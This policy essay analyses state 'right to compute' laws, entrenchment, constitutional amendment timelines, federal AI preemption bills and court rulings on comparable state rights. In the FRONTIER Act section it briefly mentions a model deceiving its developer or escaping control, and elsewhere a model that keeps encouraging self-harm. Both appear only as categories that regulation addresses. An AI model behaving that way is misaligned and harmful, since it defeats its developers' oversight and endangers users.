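Posner and Vermeule defend entrenchment largely on the ground that it makes a government's promises more credible. A lender might charge a government less interest if a later government needed a supermajority to repudiate the debt. By the same reasoning, a company might be more willing to build a data centre in a state that could credibly promise to leave it alone. They also argue that entrenchment lets a legislature take a contentious question off the agenda and get on with other business, and that some policy areas need more stability than ordinary statutes provide.

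Posner and Vermeule compare entrenchment with the sunset clause, which everyone agrees is valid, and see no principled difference between making a law expire and preventing successors from repealing it. The obvious objection is that a majority can immediately vote to re-enact an expired law, while a majority facing an entrenched law cannot get what it wants by voting for it. They answer that this assumes the later majority has a right to repeal, which is the point in dispute. That may be a fair answer as constitutional theory, but it doesn't help a legislature that has new evidence and can't act on it because the law is entrenched.

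Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) replied to them directly in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, and Levinson and Sachs summarise this reply and other critics' objections. The critics argue that later legislatures have more information than earlier ones, so a lock preserves mistakes and outdated decisions. A lock also lets a majority with extreme or unusual views do damage that outlasts its time in office, and it breaks the link between legislation and what voters currently want.

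The nineteenth-century version of this worry was that legislatures might entrench laws on one subject after another until their successors had nothing left to decide. Posner and Vermeule reply that new technology and social change keep producing questions that earlier legislatures could not have foreseen, so later ones will always have something to decide. That is reassuring about a law on bicycles in a park, but less so about a right to compute, because Montana's definition of computational resources extends to nearly any technology that handles information, including technology nobody has invented yet. If a law that broad were truly entrenched, it would cover many of the new questions in advance.

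The courts have not adopted Posner and Vermeule's proposal, so nobody can yet pass an unrepealable AI statute. Levinson and Sachs doubt that the ban on entrenchment achieves much. It applies to formal entrenchment, where a legal rule makes a policy harder to change. Politicians can often get the same result through practical entrenchment, where the obstacle is political. In 2011, for example, Wisconsin Republicans cut back the bargaining rights of most public-sector unions, which had funded and organised their opponents' campaigns. This made it harder for the other party to win and reverse Republican policies, even though the election rules stayed the same.

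A law can last without being entrenched in either sense, as laws against murder do because people keep supporting them. Levinson and Sachs therefore ask whether something is stopping a present majority from getting its way. If Montana keeps its act for 30 years because voters like it, the act isn't entrenched. If most voters want it gone, but data centre owners who came because of the act can block every repeal bill in committee, the act is entrenched in practice even though any legislature could legally repeal it.

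Contracts fall between formal and practical limits on later legislatures. Levinson and Sachs note that opponents of regulation could have the government sign agreements to reimburse companies for the cost of any future rules. A state might offer an AI company such an agreement in return for a large investment. A later legislature could still regulate, but it would have to pay. The Supreme Court has been inconsistent about enforcing such promises since the early nineteenth century. It has enforced some government contracts against later legislatures, but in 1880 it held that a state cannot bargain away its power to protect the public. A company with a signed agreement might therefore have firmer financial protection than one that relied on a right-to-compute statute.

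### Votes needed to undo each kind of law

A legislature can formally bind its successors only by relying on the state constitution. Some states protect voter-approved laws from the legislature, and all states protect constitutional amendments from it.

| How the right became law | Whom it binds | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute, as in Montana | Agencies, cities and counties, but no later legislature | A majority of each house and the governor's signature |
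| Ordinary statute, as proposed in Ohio | Agencies and localities, with the General Assembly exempt by name | The same |
| Voter-approved statute in Arizona | The legislature as well | A majority of voters. The legislature cannot repeal it, and needs three-fourths of each house to amend it |
| Voter-approved statute in California, on the model of Proposition 22 | The legislature as well | A majority of voters. The legislature needs seven-eighths of each house to amend it |
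| Constitutional amendment in Montana | All state and local government | 100 of 150 legislators or a citizen petition, then a majority of voters |
| Constitutional amendment in New Hampshire | All state and local government | 60 percent of each chamber, then two-thirds of voters |

Arizona's constitution has limited the legislature's power over voter-approved laws since 1998, when voters adopted the Voter Protection Act, listed as Proposition 105 in the Arizona Secretary of State's *1998 Ballot Propositions* (1998). The current constitutional text, published by the Arizona Legislature as *Legislative authority; initiative and referendum*, bars legislators from repealing a voter-approved measure, even by unanimous vote. They can amend one only if three-fourths of each house agree and the change "furthers the purposes" of the measure. The same conditions apply to any new law that supersedes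 the measure even in part, so legislators can't get around it by passing a conflicting statute, as they could in Montana.

If Arizonans had approved a right to compute in Montana's words, a licensing requirement for large AI models that failed the strict test would supersede part of the measure and could not plausibly further its purposes. The legislature would have to put the requirement to the voters, as the constitution allows, and wait for the next general election.

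California lets the people who write an initiative decide how hard it will be to amend. The legislature can't change a voter-approved statute without voters' approval unless the statute permits it. Proposition 22, which Uber, Lyft and other companies backed in 2020, classifies most app-based drivers as independent contractors and passed with about 59 percent of the vote. It lets the legislature make amendments consistent with its purpose, but only by a seven-eighths vote of each house, so six of California's 40 senators can block one. An AI company could sponsor an initiative on the same model without any legislator's support. Reversing it would take another statewide vote, which the legislature can call by an ordinary majority.

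The Montana Legislature's *Amendment by legislative referendum* (2025) says that an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of all legislators, counted together rather than house by house, and then a majority of the voters who vote on the question. Ballotpedia's *Montana Constitution* puts the legislative threshold at 100 of 150 members and adds that the governor's signature isn't required. The Right to Compute Act received 111 votes, so if all those legislators had been willing to write the right into the constitution, they could have sent it to the voters in 2025. If voters had approved it, the legislature would then have needed 100 votes to propose removing it.

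Under one definition that Levinson and Sachs discuss, such an amendment would not be entrenched, because removing it would be no harder than adopting it was. Raising the voting threshold later could change that. The Montana Legislature's *House Bill No. 822*, introduced in 2025, proposed raising the share of voters needed for a referred amendment from a majority to three-fifths. If a rule like that had taken effect after 51 percent of voters adopted a right-to-compute amendment, even 59 percent could not have repealed it by the same route.

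New Hampshire already requires approval from two-thirds of voters, which can defeat proposals that few politicians oppose. In 2022, an amendment to delete references to the register of probate, a county office, fell short. Ballotpedia's *New Hampshire voters to decide amendment to eliminate register of probate references* (2026) reports that legislators approved a similar measure for the November 2026 ballot by 325–15 in the House and 23–1 in the Senate. Even this minor amendment had to wait four years for a second attempt, and a campaign to remove a right to compute would also face organised opponents.

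State constitutions are nonetheless far easier to amend than the federal one. They gain 1.3 amendments a year on average, according to a count by the political scientist John Dinan, reported in *The People and Their Constitutions* (Marshfield 2019). Dinan also found that reformers often choose an amendment because it will bind future officials. Because state constitutions are easier to amend, a right to compute can be removed from one, but it is also fairly easy to add.

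### How long it would take in Montana

Even with enough votes, Montana may have to wait to act, because its legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years, for at most 90 working days. Suppose convincing evidence of harm from an AI system appears in June 2027, just after that year's session has ended, and every vote needed to act on it is available from the first day. The table shows how soon Montana could respond.

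| Event | Date | Months after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A special session changes the statute, if someone calls one over the summer | September 2027 | 3 |
| Voters decide on a citizen initiative, or on an amendment that a special session referred | November 2028 | 17 |
| The next regular session opens | January 2029 | 19 |
| The governor signs a bill from that session, if it moves as fast as the 2025 act | April 2029 | 22 |
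| Voters decide on an amendment referred in that session | November 2030 | 41 |
| That amendment takes effect, unless it sets a different date | July 2031 | 49 |

Most of the wait for a new statute in Montana comes from the legislature's schedule. The legislature would not meet until January 2029 even if it had never passed the Right to Compute Act, and it could then override the act in the same bill that imposed a new restriction. The reversal delay is therefore close to zero for a rule that only the legislature would have made anyway.

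A county that could otherwise have adopted an ordinance by September 2027 might have to wait until April 2029 for the legislature to free it from the act, a reversal delay of 19 months. It could avoid the wait only if it could meet the strict test and was willing to defend its ordinance in court. An agency that already had the authority to write a rule would be in the same position.

The legislature faces a much longer delay if the right is in the constitution. Legislators could pass the restriction in 2029 and make it conditional on voters approving a constitutional amendment, with both taking effect together. If the amendment took effect as soon as voters approved it, the restriction would begin in November 2030, 19 months later than without the constitutional right. If the amendment instead took effect on the default date of July 2031, the delay would be 27 months. If voters rejected the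 amendment, the legislature could try again in its 2031 session, but voters would not decide on it until November 2032.

A special session could bring the vote on an amendment forward from November 2030 to November 2028. Either the governor or a majority of legislators can call one. Greg Gianforte, who signed the Right to Compute Act, is due to remain governor until January 2029, so in 2027 either he would have to change his mind or 76 legislators would have to call the session without him. Referring an amendment would still take 100 votes.

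A citizen initiative doesn't depend on the legislature. Montanans can propose both statutes and constitutional amendments by petition. Organisers who began in June 2027 would have about a year to collect signatures for the November 2028 ballot, and could get a vote two months before the next regular legislative session opened. Bannon (2023), in *Learning from State Constitutional Amendments*, counts only 18 states where voters can put a constitutional amendment on the ballot themselves, and New Hampshire isn't one of them.

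New Hampshire's calendar is quicker in other ways, however. Its legislature meets every year, so it could override a right-to-compute statute in early 2028, or refer an amendment in time for that November's election. Voters could then remove a constitutional right 17 months after the evidence appeared, compared with 41 months by the regular route in Montana. Removal would need two-thirds of the vote, and if it failed, voters would have to wait at least two years to try again.

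## Federal laws that stop states from regulating AI

Montanans could remove any of their own state's obstacles to AI regulation, given enough votes and time, but they could not remove a federal one, because a valid act of Congress overrides conflicting state law, including state constitutions. If Congress barred the states from regulating AI, Congress would have to lift the bar itself, which ordinarily takes a majority of the House, 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature.

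By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law barring states from regulating AI. Its members had written several bills to do so, which differ widely in which state powers they would remove and what they would replace them with.

### Floors, ceilings and gaps

Floor preemption lets states set stricter rules than the federal law, while ceiling preemption does not. For example, if a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious accident, a state could require the report within five days only under floor preemption.

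Congress can preempt state laws without putting a federal rule in their place. For example, it could forbid states to require accident reports without requiring any itself, and developers would then owe reports to nobody. Even when Congress does plan a federal replacement, there can be a few years with no rules in force, because a ban on state laws takes effect at once while a federal agency needs time to hire staff and write rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem about a House draft from June 2026. The draft relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet, so if Congress enacted the preemption first, it could remove state laws years before the federal replacement worked.

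### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

The first major proposal set no federal rules to replace the state laws it blocked. House Republicans put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill at the centre of President Trump's agenda. Under the text reprinted by Hung (2026), no state or locality could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025.

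The moratorium's scope was unclear. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described it as a bar on laws that specifically target AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that favours AI safeguards, thought the language could also reach state laws on social media algorithms and data privacy. Proposals of this kind often exempt "generally applicable" laws, which don't single out AI, but Bullock, a legal researcher, finds very little agreement among experts about what the phrase means. An ordinary ban on discrimination in hiring would presumably qualify, but a privacy law with one section on automated decisions is harder to classify, and a state might have had to go to court to find out whether it was exempt.

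The Senate took up the bill under budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with little bearing on taxes or spending. Senators therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. On 1 July they voted 99–1 to remove it, and the bill became law three days later. The moratorium would have been easier to pass than to repeal, because a later bill that only gave the states their powers back would have had little to do with the budget and so would probably have needed 60 votes.

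Senators disliked the moratorium less than the 99–1 vote suggests. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank that opposed it, says it failed because of how it had to be drafted to fit the reconciliation rules, rather than because of near-unanimous opposition. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, soon promised to revive the moratorium. He also proposed letting AI companies seek the suspension of federal rules that they say hold them back. If Congress had passed both, states could not have regulated AI, and companies could have escaped existing federal rules more easily.

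Later in 2025, supporters tried to add preemption to a must-pass bill, but that attempt failed too. LawAI, a legal research institute, noted that supporters made the attempt at the last minute and before anyone had published the text.

### What a president can do alone

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed officials to challenge some of them and singled out the Colorado AI Act for its ban on "algorithmic discrimination". It also called for a recommendation for a federal bill to preempt state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

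An executive order can't repeal a state statute. It directs federal officials, who have only the powers that the Constitution and Congress give them. Super Lawyers' *State vs. Federal AI Regulation* points out that Congress has passed no new law regulating AI, so the administration needs other grounds for challenging a state law. It could argue that the law conflicts with an older federal statute, or that it violates the Constitution, for example by burdening trade between states. The trade argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pig housing even though nearly all the cost fell on farmers in other states.

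A state can keep enforcing its law until a judge stops it, and a later president can revoke the order. The order can still slow state regulation if legislators drop bills because they fear a lawsuit or the loss of federal money. The Yellowstone County commissioners hesitated in a similar way because they didn't know what Montana's act allowed them to do.

The White House published its framework for a federal bill in March 2026. The bill would end state regulation of AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning power over data centres, and control of their own agencies' use of AI.

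### The June 2026 draft

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed the three-year moratorium in their Great American AI Act, which they released on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before it is introduced. The draft would replace the state and local laws it displaced with federal requirements, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They would also have to hire a federally licensed private organisation to audit them and judge whether their precautions were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

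The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, would run the system. The draft authorises $100 million a year for the center, compared with its current budget of $15 million, but a later Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

States would keep their laws on how people use and deploy AI, along with general laws and common law claims such as product liability. State attorneys general could receive the companies' confidential reports and enforce the federal standards in court. Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the three-year limit is meant to force Congress "to remain engaged on this issue".

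The same document lists California laws that would lose force, which show how a federal ceiling can leave gaps even when a bill includes substantial federal rules. California requires developers of any size to post summaries of their training data. The draft would require disclosure only from the largest developers, so small companies would not have to post a summary. Part of another California law requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video that their systems generate. The draft would replace that requirement with voluntary standards written by a federal agency. There are reasons for both choices, since start-ups may find the paperwork hard to afford and mandatory watermarks may not work. But if either choice proved mistaken, California could not correct it until the preemption expired.

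Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones). The law firm DLA Piper's analysis, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), says the preemption could displace all three laws. LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but concluded that Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

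### The FRONTIER Act

The two representatives introduced a narrower bill the next month. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they manage catastrophic risk, submitting to outside audits or approval, and reporting incidents. The preemption section has no expiry date, and the bill does not define "new." The word might cover any duty beyond the federal ones, or only duties that a state adopts after the bill passes. Under the second reading, California could keep enforcing its existing law.

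The FRONTIER Act would block three of the five hypothetical rules tested earlier against Montana's act. One is incident reporting, which was among the easiest to defend in Montana. The other two are mandatory outside testing and a licence to train large models, both aimed at catastrophic risks. A strict liability rule would probably survive, because it requires no disclosure, audit or report. A temporary halt to a dangerous capability might also survive, although a court could decide that it interfered with the federal emergency powers in the same bill. States would therefore lose the rules that produce evidence but keep some of the more forceful ones. The bill would partly make up for the lost evidence by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive federal reports.

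Those reports would not cover everything a state might want to know. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company would have to report harm from such a risk, theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. One adult's death after months of conversation with a chatbot would not ordinarily fit any of these categories. Yet the bill would stop states from requiring developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", however minor the incident. A state might keep its reporting rule by applying it to whoever operates the chatbot instead of the developer, or by limiting it to minors, whom the bill lets states protect.

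Some companies would also owe no federal duties even though states could not regulate them. The duties to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit would apply to a developer that has trained a model above a computing threshold, has taken in more than $50 million, and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A company that trained such a model but spent less than $1 billion would escape both duties, and states could not impose their own. The Commerce Department could raise the revenue and spending thresholds but could not lower them. Each increase would exempt more companies from the federal duties without allowing states to regulate them.

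The bill gives the federal government emergency powers that no state agency in Montana has. If the Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary can suspend its development or use for up to 45 days, without advance notice if there is no time to give it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after a new finding. Anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

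The bill makes this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It also bars courts from reading any other law as allowing such a restriction unless that law expressly refers to this section. This would not bind a later Congress, but if that Congress forgot to mention the section, its new law might be ineffective. The drafters of the Affordable Care Act made a similar omission when they failed to exempt it from the Religious Freedom Restoration Act.

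The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

### The autumn proposals

Senate negotiators have worked on a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

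Three House members have since proposed minimum federal standards that states could add to. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, outlined their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

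| Proposal | What states may not do | For how long | Federal authority in its place | State powers that survive | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Enforce laws regulating AI | Ten years | None | General laws, with the boundary in dispute | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |
| December 2025 order | Nothing, by its own force | Until a president revokes it | No new authority; officials may sue | All, unless a court rules otherwise | Signed; not a statute |
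| Great American AI Act | Target the development of AI models | Three years | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors, fines | Laws on use and deployment, general laws, common law claims | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Impose new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports | No expiry date in the preemption section | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | General laws, most rules on use, protection of minors, state procurement | Introduced in the House; not law |
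| SAFE AI Act | Nothing stricter than the federal minimum is off limits | Does not apply | Safety frameworks, incident reports, penalties, emergency power | Stronger state protections | Discussion draft |

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### A national standard or fifty state laws

The best argument for a ceiling is that the strictest state's rules on training and testing may become the rules for the whole country, although most Americans can't vote in that state. A car dealer can follow Ohio's rules in Ohio, but an AI developer usually releases one model everywhere and can't cheaply train a separate one for each state. Thierer asks Congress to stop "parochial AI mandates" from reaching beyond state borders in this way (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). Representative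 Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the Obernolte–Trahan proposals, warns that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the United States to fall behind China (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

The danger is also national. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argue that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". If a model helped someone start an epidemic, careful regulation in California would do little to protect Californians if the developer were in Texas.

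So far, though, frontier developers have faced far fewer than fifty regimes. Trahan's office named three state frontier laws in June 2026, and they were similar enough for one federal draft to incorporate them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international approaches, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. This finding weakens the claim that states are crushing the industry. But states could still pass stricter laws, and one in a large state would be enough to bind a national developer.

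The history of these laws is good evidence for letting states go first. After the Senate removed the moratorium, California's governor signed a frontier AI law in September 2025 and New York's governor signed one in December. Illinois legislators passed theirs in 2026. If the moratorium had survived, states could not have enforced any of these laws, and legislators might not have passed them. Obernolte and Trahan would then have had no state laws to copy when they wrote the June draft.

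One compromise would let Congress set the rules on AI development and leave the rules on use to the states. This would address the strongest complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because a company can change how it offers a chatbot in one state more easily than it can retrain the model. But training causes some of the harms that appear in use. If a model keeps encouraging self-harm despite filters, a state could punish the company that offers it but could not require the developer to test for the fault before release.

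State laws also cover risks that a federal bill may never mention. A coalition letter to the Senate majority leader, published by Check My Ads, cites laws in Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky that require a self-driving system to be able to stop safely if it fails. The coalition is more concerned that preemption would end the states' authority to act later on problems that Congress hasn't considered.

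### When Congress gains the option and when nobody has it

Preemption takes an option away from the states, but the country as a whole keeps it if a federal agency can restrict the same conduct on the same evidence. Otherwise, nobody can act on the evidence until Congress passes another law.

In the earlier example, convincing evidence of harm arrives in June 2027. New Hampshire could pass a restriction in early 2028, and Montana in April 2029. Unless Congress stepped in, the 2025 moratorium would have prevented both states from enforcing their restrictions until July 2035, a reversal delay of about seven years for New Hampshire and six for Montana. If the June 2026 draft had become law on 1 January 2027, its preemption would end on 1 January 2030. New Hampshire would then wait nearly two years and Montana about eight months. Both would wait longer if Congress renewed the ban, as it has renewed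 other temporary bans.

The moratorium barred states only from enforcing AI laws, so a state could have passed one and kept it ready for the day the ban ended. The FRONTIER Act's wording, "adopt or enforce", would prevent even that preparation. The Act has no expiry date, so its ban would last until Congress changed the law.

The FRONTIER Act would nevertheless let the federal government respond to some dangers much faster than the states could. If tests showed in June 2027 that a new model could shut down hospital networks across the country, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its use at once, while Montana's legislature might not meet until 2029. In that case, the option to act would have moved from the states to an official better able to use it. The emergency power could not be used against a harm that built up slowly and never put 50 people at risk in one incident. States might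 still be able to act through their laws on use or liability, but they could not require the developer to provide the incident reports that would help them decide whether to act.

Even federal officials who have the power to act may not use it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary "may" issue an order, so a secretary who distrusted the evidence, or whose president did, could decline. Trahan's office argued that under the June draft, enforcement by state attorneys general keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure". That is true when a company breaks a federal rule, but state enforcement can't make up for a federal rule that is too weak, because attorneys general can enforce only the existing standard.

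A federal floor would let Congress set minimum rules for AI while leaving states free to set stricter ones. If the SAFE AI Act became law and a federal official declined to act, California could still write a stricter rule, and developers would bear the cost of complying with it.

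## How courts have applied comparable state constitutional rights

A right to compute in a state constitution would bind the legislature, but judges would decide how tightly. They have no earlier rulings on such a right, but courts have ruled on other broad rights in state constitutions, including rights to farm, to own guns and to live in a healthy environment. Most laws challenged under the farming and gun rights survived. The environmental rights looked weak or limited for decades before courts used them to strike down major statutes.

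### Missouri's right to do stem cell research

In November 2006 Missouri voters approved an amendment under which "any stem cell research permitted under federal law may be conducted in Missouri". *Constitutional Amendment 2* (2006), published by the Missouri Secretary of State, counts research as permitted if federal law doesn't prohibit it, whether or not federal money is available. The amendment is the closest parallel to a constitutional right to compute because it protects a field of technology from later restriction by the state legislature where Congress hasn't prohibited it.

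The amendment itself limits this research. Researchers may not clone a human being, create embryos by fertilisation solely for research, or buy and sell embryos and eggs. They may not take stem cells from an embryo more than 14 days after cell division begins, not counting time spent frozen. Laboratories that work with embryonic cells must have an oversight committee and publish an annual report. General laws on medical practice and patient safety still apply, but only if they do not "prevent, restrict, obstruct, or discourage" the permitted research.

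Missouri's legislature cannot add to these limits. Montana's Right to Compute Act lets the state defend a restriction by proving that it serves a compelling interest, but Missouri's amendment has no such exception. If new evidence showed that a technique was dangerous, the legislature could not ban it on its own. It would have to ask voters to change the constitution or persuade Congress to act.

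Tying the right to federal law avoids the circularity in Montana's phrase "lawful purposes". Missouri legislators cannot narrow the right by outlawing the research, because only federal prohibitions count. But the wording also means that Congress could take away Missouri researchers' state constitutional protection for a technique by banning it, without any vote in Missouri.

The same wording would severely restrict a state that adopted it for AI. Federal law prohibits very little in the training and release of models, so nearly everything developers do would be permitted. The state could not require a licence or a test before release, or halt a dangerous capability. A developer could argue that incident reporting and strict liability "discourage" development too. All five hypothetical rules tested earlier against Montana's act would be at risk, including the reporting rule that Montana could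 probably defend.

Missouri's amendment passed by 51 percent to 49, but its opponents did not give up. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Stem cell movement in Missouri suffers setbacks* reports that over the next eight months, conservative legislators stripped funding from several life science projects, including a $150 million research centre at the University of Missouri. The Stowers Institute, a Kansas City research organisation whose founders had paid for most of the $30 million campaign for the amendment, halted a $300 million expansion. Kevin Eggan, a Harvard scientist who had considered moving to Missouri, said he could not go to a place where his research might become illegal.

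*Stowers Stem Cell Research on Hold* (Weiss, 2007) quotes the institute's spokesperson as saying there had been "almost immediate efforts to overturn" the amendment. One was a 2007 Missouri Senate resolution to repeal and replace the section, which would have required another statewide vote. Opponents could no longer pass a ban through the legislature alone, but their campaign still worried researchers.

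The drafters anticipated that officials might use the budget to discourage stem cell research, so the amendment bars them from cutting an institution's other public funds for that purpose. The ban is hard to enforce because legislators can have many reasons for not funding a building, and a university would have to prove that they meant to discourage the research.

The Supreme Court of Missouri resolved a related funding dispute without deciding how far the state's stem cell right extends. In 2011 legislators passed a science and innovation bill but made it depend on the passage of a separate tax bill, which failed. The science bill lacked the safeguards that abortion opponents wanted against spending on embryonic research, according to Missouri Digital News' *Mo. abortion groups challenge contingency in opposing MOSIRA funding*. The opponents sued, and in *Missouri Roundtable for Life, Inc.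 v. State* (2013) the court ruled for them because the contingency violated the rule that a bill may have only one subject.

### The right to farm

Voters added a right to farm to the state constitution in North Dakota in 2012 and in Missouri in 2014. Oklahoma voters rejected one in 2016. Missouri's amendment makes farmers' and ranchers' right to carry on their usual practices "forever guaranteed", subject to the powers the constitution gives local governments. It doesn't name a test for judges to apply. When opponents challenged the ballot summary in 2015, the Missouri Supreme Court held that "forever guaranteed" did not mean free from regulation, according to the Iowa State University Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation.

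Mark Shanklin tried to use Missouri's constitutional right to farm as a defence to drug charges. St. Louis detectives had noticed a house using an unusual amount of electricity and found more than 300 marijuana plants there. Shanklin argued that growing them was a farming practice. In *State of Missouri v. Mark Shanklin* (2017), the Supreme Court of Missouri unanimously disagreed. It held that the amendment protects "lawful" farming practices, although that word does not appear in it, and that voters had shown no intention of repealing decades-old drug laws.

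The judges in *Shanklin* asked what the law had prohibited when voters approved the right. If a court read a right to compute in the same way, a state could keep enforcing its existing laws against hacking and fraud. The ruling is much less helpful to a state that wants to ban something that was legal when voters adopted the right, and most AI development is legal now. Cannabis Business Times reports that in a later Missouri appeal, which did involve a licensing system, the court rejected a right-to-farm challenge over marijuana licences.

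A Missouri dispute over deer gives a better idea of how a new safety rule might fare in court. Chronic wasting disease is fatal to deer and elk and has no cure. It incubates for roughly 18 months, and the only approved test requires a dead animal, so a deer can infect others long before anyone knows it is ill. Missouri first detected the disease in 2010, at a private hunting ranch. After finding more cases, the state's Conservation Commission proposed to ban imports of captive deer and elk, starting in January 2015. It also wanted stronger fences, better records and more veterinary inspections.

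Deer breeders and hunting ranches sued. A trial judge suspended the rules and, after a trial, ruled them invalid, partly for infringing the right to farm. The state's highest court reversed that decision in July 2018, three and a half years after the rules were due to begin. The right to farm was not the only cause of the delay, because the trial judge also accepted the breeders' argument that captive deer were not "wildlife" that the commission could regulate. Still, the case shows that a lawsuit can delay a rule against a spreading and partly hidden harm even if the state eventually wins.

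In *Donald Hill, et al. v. Missouri Department of Conservation, et al* (2018), the Supreme Court of Missouri ruled for the state, but its reasons would be little use to an AI regulator. The court noted that the conservation commission gets its power over wildlife from the state constitution and that the state had closely regulated captive deer for nearly a century. A state AI office would ordinarily get its powers from a statute, and no state has regulated model training for that long.

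The judges admitted in the same opinion that the "precise contours" of the protected farming practices "are difficult to identify", as is the kind of protection they receive. They saw no need to settle either question. Four years after voters adopted the right, the state's highest court still had not said what test a new farm rule would have to pass.

### Strict scrutiny of gun laws

The Louisiana and Missouri constitutions require strict scrutiny of gun laws, as a Montana statute does for restrictions on computing. Louisiana's amendment, which 73 percent of voters approved in 2012, calls the right to keep and bear arms fundamental and says that "any restriction of this right shall be subject to strict scrutiny". It also removed a sentence that expressly allowed laws against carrying concealed weapons.

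Within months, people facing gun charges were asking judges to strike down the state's ban on possession by felons. In March 2013 a New Orleans judge struck it down in a case involving six defendants (JURIST, *Louisiana judge strikes down firearm possession ban for felons*, 2013). That December, in *Louisiana v. Draughter* (Clark, 2013), the Louisiana Supreme Court upheld the ban for felons still under state supervision but left open whether the state could disarm people who had finished their sentences. One trial judge then threw out charges against two such defendants, while a judge in another parish let a similar charge proceed against a third man, Eberhardt.

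In *State v. Eberhardt*, Hughes (2014) wrote for the court that Louisiana's ban on gun possession by people convicted of listed crimes survived strict scrutiny. The list included violent felonies, burglaries and drug felonies, and the ban applied until a person had gone ten years after their sentence without another felony conviction. The court accepted "a long history, a substantial consensus, and simple common sense" as enough evidence that the law was justified. It also quoted the amendment's sponsor, who had assured fellow senators that the state's roughly forty gun laws would "stay in effect".

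By then the court had also upheld laws on concealed weapons, handgun possession by minors and having a gun while possessing drugs. In the case on minors, it concluded that voters had not meant to invalidate every gun restriction, including those "yet to be enacted". A state defending a new AI rule could quote that passage, though the gun laws in these cases were old.

Missouri's 2014 amendment has even stronger language. It calls gun rights "unalienable", requires strict scrutiny and says the state shall "under no circumstances decline to protect against their infringement". It lets legislators limit the rights of "convicted violent felons". Defendants with nonviolent convictions argued that the legislature therefore could not disarm anyone else, and several trial judges agreed. The Supreme Court of Missouri reversed two of those rulings in *State of Missouri v. Raymond Robinson* (2016).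 On the same day it reversed another, over two dissents, in *State of Missouri vs. Pierre Clay* (2016).

The majority in *Clay* held that the amendment had not substantially changed the right to bear arms, because strict scrutiny already applied and no more "robust" version of the test existed. Any voters who expected the amendment to make gun laws much harder to defend were mistaken. A court could treat a constitutional right to compute the same way if it decided that property and free-speech rights already protected computing. This seems less likely, because there is no established test for computing laws that an amendment could restate.

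*State of Missouri v. Marcus Merritt* (2015), in which the Supreme Court of Missouri applied the older wording of the right, shows most clearly how much a judge demands under strict scrutiny. Merritt had a 1986 federal conviction for distributing the drug PCP and was charged with possessing three guns in 2012. Missouri's ban on gun possession by felons covered every felony, lasted for life and made no exception for self-defence. Merritt listed several narrower laws that the legislature could have passed, such as one limited to violent felonies or to a period of years. The court upheld the ban, holding that narrow tailoring does not require a state to exhaust every conceivable alternative.

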